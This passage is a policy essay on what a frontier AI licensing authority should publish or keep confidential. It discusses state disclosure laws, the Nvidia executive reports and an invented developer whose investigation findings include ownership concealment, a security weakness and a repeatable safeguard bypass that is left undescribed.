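| EU rules on AI models | The European Commission | No duty to publish | No | EU courts |

Courts are the most common outside check, but they hear a case only if someone sues, and a company that has just received its licence has no reason to. They therefore catch harsh decisions more often than lenient ones. In the table, only the royal commission on Crown and the reviews after Silicon Valley Bank failed exposed lenient supervision, and both came after the damage was done.

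### What state laws let developers redact

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first state law to regulate what frontier AI developers disclose to the public. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

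Under California's SB 53, the developer decides what to redact. The law creates no procedure for challenging a redaction and gives no official an express right to read the full text. The state's Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers or sue, and the penalty for publishing a document that doesn't comply with the law is at most $1 million per violation.

Some material goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes an injury, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers also send the Office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Only staff with a specific need may read these summaries. SB 53 exempts both kinds of report, along with safety reports from employees, from public records requests. Legislators reasoned that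 disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027, the Office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the developers' names removed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows redactions on the same grounds as California's law. An earlier version, the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees or customers. The amended text omits that ground, but a developer could still remove personal details if another law required it.

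New York also requires a large developer to name everyone who owns at least five per cent of it, or 50 per cent if it is publicly traded, under the General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the law does not specify whether the list will include their owners. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from freedom of information requests but does not mention ownership statements, so a journalist could presumably request one. A developer that failed to correct false information would owe $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of this size.

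In July 2026 Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires an annual audit from 2028. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a large developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor, whom the developer hires, can read the unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking and copying. State officials receive only the redacted report. Under a May version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the developer could keep its redactions even when officials asked for access.

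Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would let developers redact confidential business information as well as trade secrets, a broader exception than California's. It would also require them to identify and justify each redaction.

These rules cover documents that developers or their auditors write. A licensing authority would also hold bank records, interviews and intelligence reports. None of the rules' grounds for redaction clearly protects informants or people's private lives.

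### Secrecy, publication or outside review

The best argument for keeping findings secret by default is that an authority can publish a finding later but can't take back one it has published. Bank supervisors also argue that firms are more candid when findings stay confidential, and this argument is especially strong for AI developers, who know far more about their models than any regulator does. Informants and foreign governments might stop helping if findings were made public. Publishing even one security weakness could let a thief copy a dangerous model, and nobody could then recall the copy.

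But confidentiality does not guarantee candour. Crown's regulator investigated in private, and Crown still withheld documents for years.

The argument for publishing by default is that frontier AI, unlike a casino, puts people at risk who never agreed to it, for example through a biological attack planned with a model's help. Because there are so few developers, officials will deal with the same people for years and may hope to work for them, which makes regulatory capture more likely. Publication would let developers learn from each other's failures and let outsiders check whether the authority treats the President's critics and allies alike. If the authority doesn't publish its reasons, developers may leave them out of their own accounts, as drug companies in the 2015 *BMJ* study did with most of the FDA's reasons for refusing their drugs. If publication were the default, officials would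 have to justify every passage they withheld, and could not keep a file closed merely because it embarrassed them.

However, investigators who expect publication may put less in writing, and an applicant can delay a decision by suing over redactions, as Steve Wynn did. Redaction also doesn't work when the finding itself is dangerous to publish.

An authority could instead publish its decision, the main findings and why they mattered, and let an outside reviewer read the whole closed file. The reviewer would report publicly on whether the published reasons were accurate and complete. Unlike a court, the reviewer could examine approvals that nobody had challenged. Most readers could not evaluate a test of a model's security, so they would learn more from an independent expert's judgment than from a heavily redacted transcript. Britain has a comparable post in counterterrorism. The Independent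 Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside the government, can read secret material and writes reports that ministers must present to Parliament.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the public has to trust the reviewer. A reviewer whom the President could dismiss, or who hoped for a job at a developer, might approve whatever the authority did. The post would need a fixed term, its own budget, a ban on working for developers afterwards, and the power to say publicly that the authority's reasons were misleading.

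With those protections, outside review suits frontier AI better than the other two defaults, because much of the evidence is both technical and dangerous to publish. But such review would be excessive for simple facts, such as who owns a company.

### Few applicants, attackers and investors

Removing names works for security clearances, but it would not disguise an AI developer that also runs a search engine. The annual reports in California and New York may have the same problem. If developers reported only one incident in a year, readers could probably match it to a model a company had withdrawn.

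Findings that could help attackers often become safer to publish with time. Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately, set a deadline (commonly 90 days), and publish once the maker has fixed it. An authority could do the same with weaknesses in a developer's computer systems. A way around a model's safeguards is harder to deal with, because the developer may only be able to make it less reliable and it may also work on other companies' models. If people have already downloaded the model's weights, no fix will reach their copies, and the authority might have to withhold the method indefinitely.

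Findings can also move share prices. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are publicly traded, and other traded companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, own stakes in developers. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors and sets deadlines for reporting certain events, though it does not generally require companies to announce all important news immediately. Since December 2023, a publicly traded company has normally had four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that the incident is material. The US Attorney General can delay the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. That rule does not cover a weakness nobody has exploited, but a regulator's finding could still make a company's earlier assurances misleading.

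Officials could profit from unpublished findings by trading shares. An authority should therefore bar its staff from owning shares in developers and their main partners, and announce important decisions after the market closes.

### Which findings to publish

| Finding | Reason to publish | Harm | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and foreign ties | Shows who could influence the developer | May reveal private business or an intelligence source | The public, for names and stakes; cleared officials and the reviewer, for intelligence |
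| Executives' conduct | Shows whether managers are honest with regulators | Damages people over unproven or private matters | The public, if proven and relevant; otherwise the person, the decision-maker and the reviewer |
| Security weaknesses | Puts pressure on the developer to fix them | Helps thieves and spies | The developer at once; the public in outline after repair |
| Dangerous capabilities | Lets others prepare | Shows attackers what to try | The public, for the type and severity; the developer, affected rivals and responsible agencies, for the method |
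| Trade secrets | Sometimes needed to explain a decision | Helps competitors | The authority and the reviewer |
| Informants' identities | Helps others judge their motives | Invites retaliation and deters other informants | The investigator and the reviewer; the decision-maker if the case depends on it |

Ownership findings are the easiest to publish, but a five per cent disclosure threshold misses some influential parties. A lender, a supplier of computing power or an investor with a board seat may have more influence than a passive shareholder with six per cent. The authority should therefore publish special rights, such as board seats, as well as stakes.

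Deciding what to disclose about executives' conduct requires more judgment. In The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a former CIA officer said that companies hire counterintelligence experts partly to spot attempts to blackmail or coerce their executives. Investigators therefore have good reason to ask about relationships that could give a foreign government leverage. But most of what they learn about people's private lives will be irrelevant to the licence, and the authority should not publish it just because it is in the file.

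Developers will be tempted to label embarrassing safety results as trade secrets. The authority should accept the label only for specific passages that a competitor could use. It may have to remove more than informants' names to protect them, since a fact known to only two or three employees could identify its source.

### The reports about Nvidia's chief executive

In late 2026 the public learned from a newspaper of a security concern about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported on October 29 that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of one of Nvidia's major customers a Chinese intelligence asset, and that she had a close relationship with Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned on November 12, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the following days. The board reinstated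 him that month after President Trump lobbied its members. Neither Lau and colleagues nor The Straits Times, which called the woman an "alleged Chinese spy", reported that Huang had passed her secrets.

The parallel is only partial, because no authority was vetting Huang for a licence. But investors had to react to a newspaper's account of an intelligence conclusion without being able to examine the basis for it. Members of Congress later questioned Huang at one private and one public hearing, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A licensing authority could also hold both private and public hearings when some of the evidence is secret.

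### An invented application

The author inferred the schedule below from the cases above, and no legislature has adopted it. Suppose that Congress has created an authority whose investigators report to a separate panel that decides on licences, and that an outside reviewer can read every file. Harrow Point, a fictional, publicly traded AI developer, applies for a licence.

| Stage | What Harrow Point receives | What the authority tells the press |
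|---|---|---|
| Application | The legal tests and a timetable | The company's name, its declared owners and the timetable |
| Investigation | Immediate warning of any danger | That the application is pending, with no comment on the evidence |
| Provisional finding | The findings, the evidence and 30 days to reply | The general subjects, and that the panel has not decided |
| Decision | The factual passages ten days early, and the outcome shortly before publication | The outcome, the reasons, the conditions, each panel member's vote and the company's reply |
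| Withdrawal | A list of unresolved findings | The date, the stage reached, the unresolved subjects and what happens to models already on sale |

The investigators make four findings. The application did not mention that a fund that owns seven per cent of Harrow Point gets most of its money from a foreign government. A single engineer can copy the company's best model without anyone's approval. Testers can get past the model's safeguards in eight out of ten attempts, using a method that others could repeat. A senior executive is in a relationship with someone who works for the fund.

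The authority tells Harrow Point about the security weakness and the bypass on the day it confirms them, because waiting for a formal report would leave the model exposed for months. It also confidentially warns any developers whose models may have the same flaw. It does not tell them about the fund or the relationship.

When reporters ask about rumours, the authority declines to comment, even if the rumours are false. If it denied only the false ones, reporters would take its silence about the others as confirmation. It would make an exception if people could protect themselves by acting at once, as in the British case of the claims company.

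At the provisional finding stage, Harrow Point receives the evidence, with a specific summary of anything classified. The executive separately receives the passage about her and can hire her own lawyer, since her interests may differ from the company's.

Harrow Point's lawyers conclude that it must tell investors about the findings, which could make it lose the licence. The authority issues its own short statement at the same time so that the public doesn't have only the company's version, as it did with MGM in New Jersey. The statement lists ownership, security and safeguards as the subjects. It leaves out the relationship because even a vague reference would lead reporters to search for a name among perhaps a dozen executives.

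The replies change two of the findings. The company submits emails showing that its finance director knew where the fund's money came from, so what looked like carelessness now looks like concealment. The executive proves that she told the company's lawyer about the relationship when it began and took no part in dealings with the fund. The lawyer never told the security team. Publishing the original finding about her during the investigation would have wrongly suggested that she had hidden the relationship.

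The panel grants the licence on condition that the fund sells its stake, the finance director gives up any role in regulatory filings, and two people approve every copy of the model.

In its published reasons, the authority names the fund, the foreign government and the finance director, and explains what the company concealed. It does not reveal any intelligence source. It states, without describing the security system, that one employee could copy the model and that inspectors have tested the repair. If the repair were unfinished, the authority would withhold these security findings too. It would still disclose that the reasons had a confidential section, and set a date for reviewing whether to release it.

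In its reasons, the panel identifies the kind of dangerous request the bypass involved. It reports that the method now works in one attempt out of 50, because calling the problem "fixed" would mislead the public. It also explains why it accepted the remaining risk, but does not describe the method.

The panel does not mention the relationship in its reasons. It states that Harrow Point had no reliable way for staff to report conflicts of interest, and requires the developer to create one. The outside reviewer can check that the panel did not omit the relationship merely to spare a powerful person embarrassment. If the executive had lied about the relationship and passed information to the fund, the panel would have to publish that she concealed a conflict of interest, because it could not otherwise explain why she had to leave. The public still would not need the personal details.

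**Withdrawal.** Suppose instead that Harrow Point withdraws after replying to the provisional findings. When Caesars withdrew in Massachusetts, a published accusation remained unresolved. Complete secrecy would create the opposite problem, because a company could hide a serious finding by withdrawing.

The authority therefore publishes the general subjects and Harrow Point's reply. The authority names the fund, because the company had to disclose its owners in the application and its own emails confirm the facts. It does not say that the finance director concealed the information, since the panel never ruled on that. It keeps the file in case the company applies again. If Harrow Point wants to clear its name, it can still ask the panel to rule. The executive gets a letter confirming that the authority made no finding against her.

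If Harrow Point's model is already on sale, the panel still has to deal with the security weakness and the bypass. A company should not be able to avoid a safety order by withdrawing its application.

### Leaks, corrections and replies

If a newspaper learns about the executive's relationship during the investigation, the authority should refuse to confirm the story, warn her if it knows that publication is coming, and use its access records to look for the source. The source is easier to find when few people have access to the information, which is another advantage of California's need-to-know rule for risk summaries. In the United States, the press can generally publish truthful information of public concern that it obtained lawfully, even if its source broke the law, so the authority has to prevent leaks from within.

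A leak is a poor reason to publish the rest of the file, though Lewis Strauss used the danger of a leak to justify releasing the Oppenheimer testimony. Panel members will probably read the news coverage of the leak. If they do, they should say so on the record and give the executive a chance to answer anything that might influence them. Nevada's commissioners gave Maurice Wooden a chance to respond only because of a clerical mistake.

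Some people leak because they think officials are burying a danger, so the authority's staff and the developer's employees should both be able to go to the outside reviewer. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover disclosures to the press. Davis Polk notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

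The licensing statute should let the authority correct a company's false account of a finding, even if the correction reveals a confidential fact. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority may be unable to do this. The authority should disclose only what the correction requires and should normally give the company a day's notice. SB 53 would help in some cases, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they act reasonably and in good faith. Harrow Point might break that rule by calling a repeatable bypass "theoretical", but probably not by lying about the fund.

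The authority will also make mistakes. It should attach each correction to the original document and send it to every agency that received the error. Harrow Point would catch some mistakes during its ten days with the factual passages before publication, and its reply would appear beside the reasons. The executive is in a harder position because a public reply would reveal the relationship. She alone should decide whether to publish the letter clearing her.
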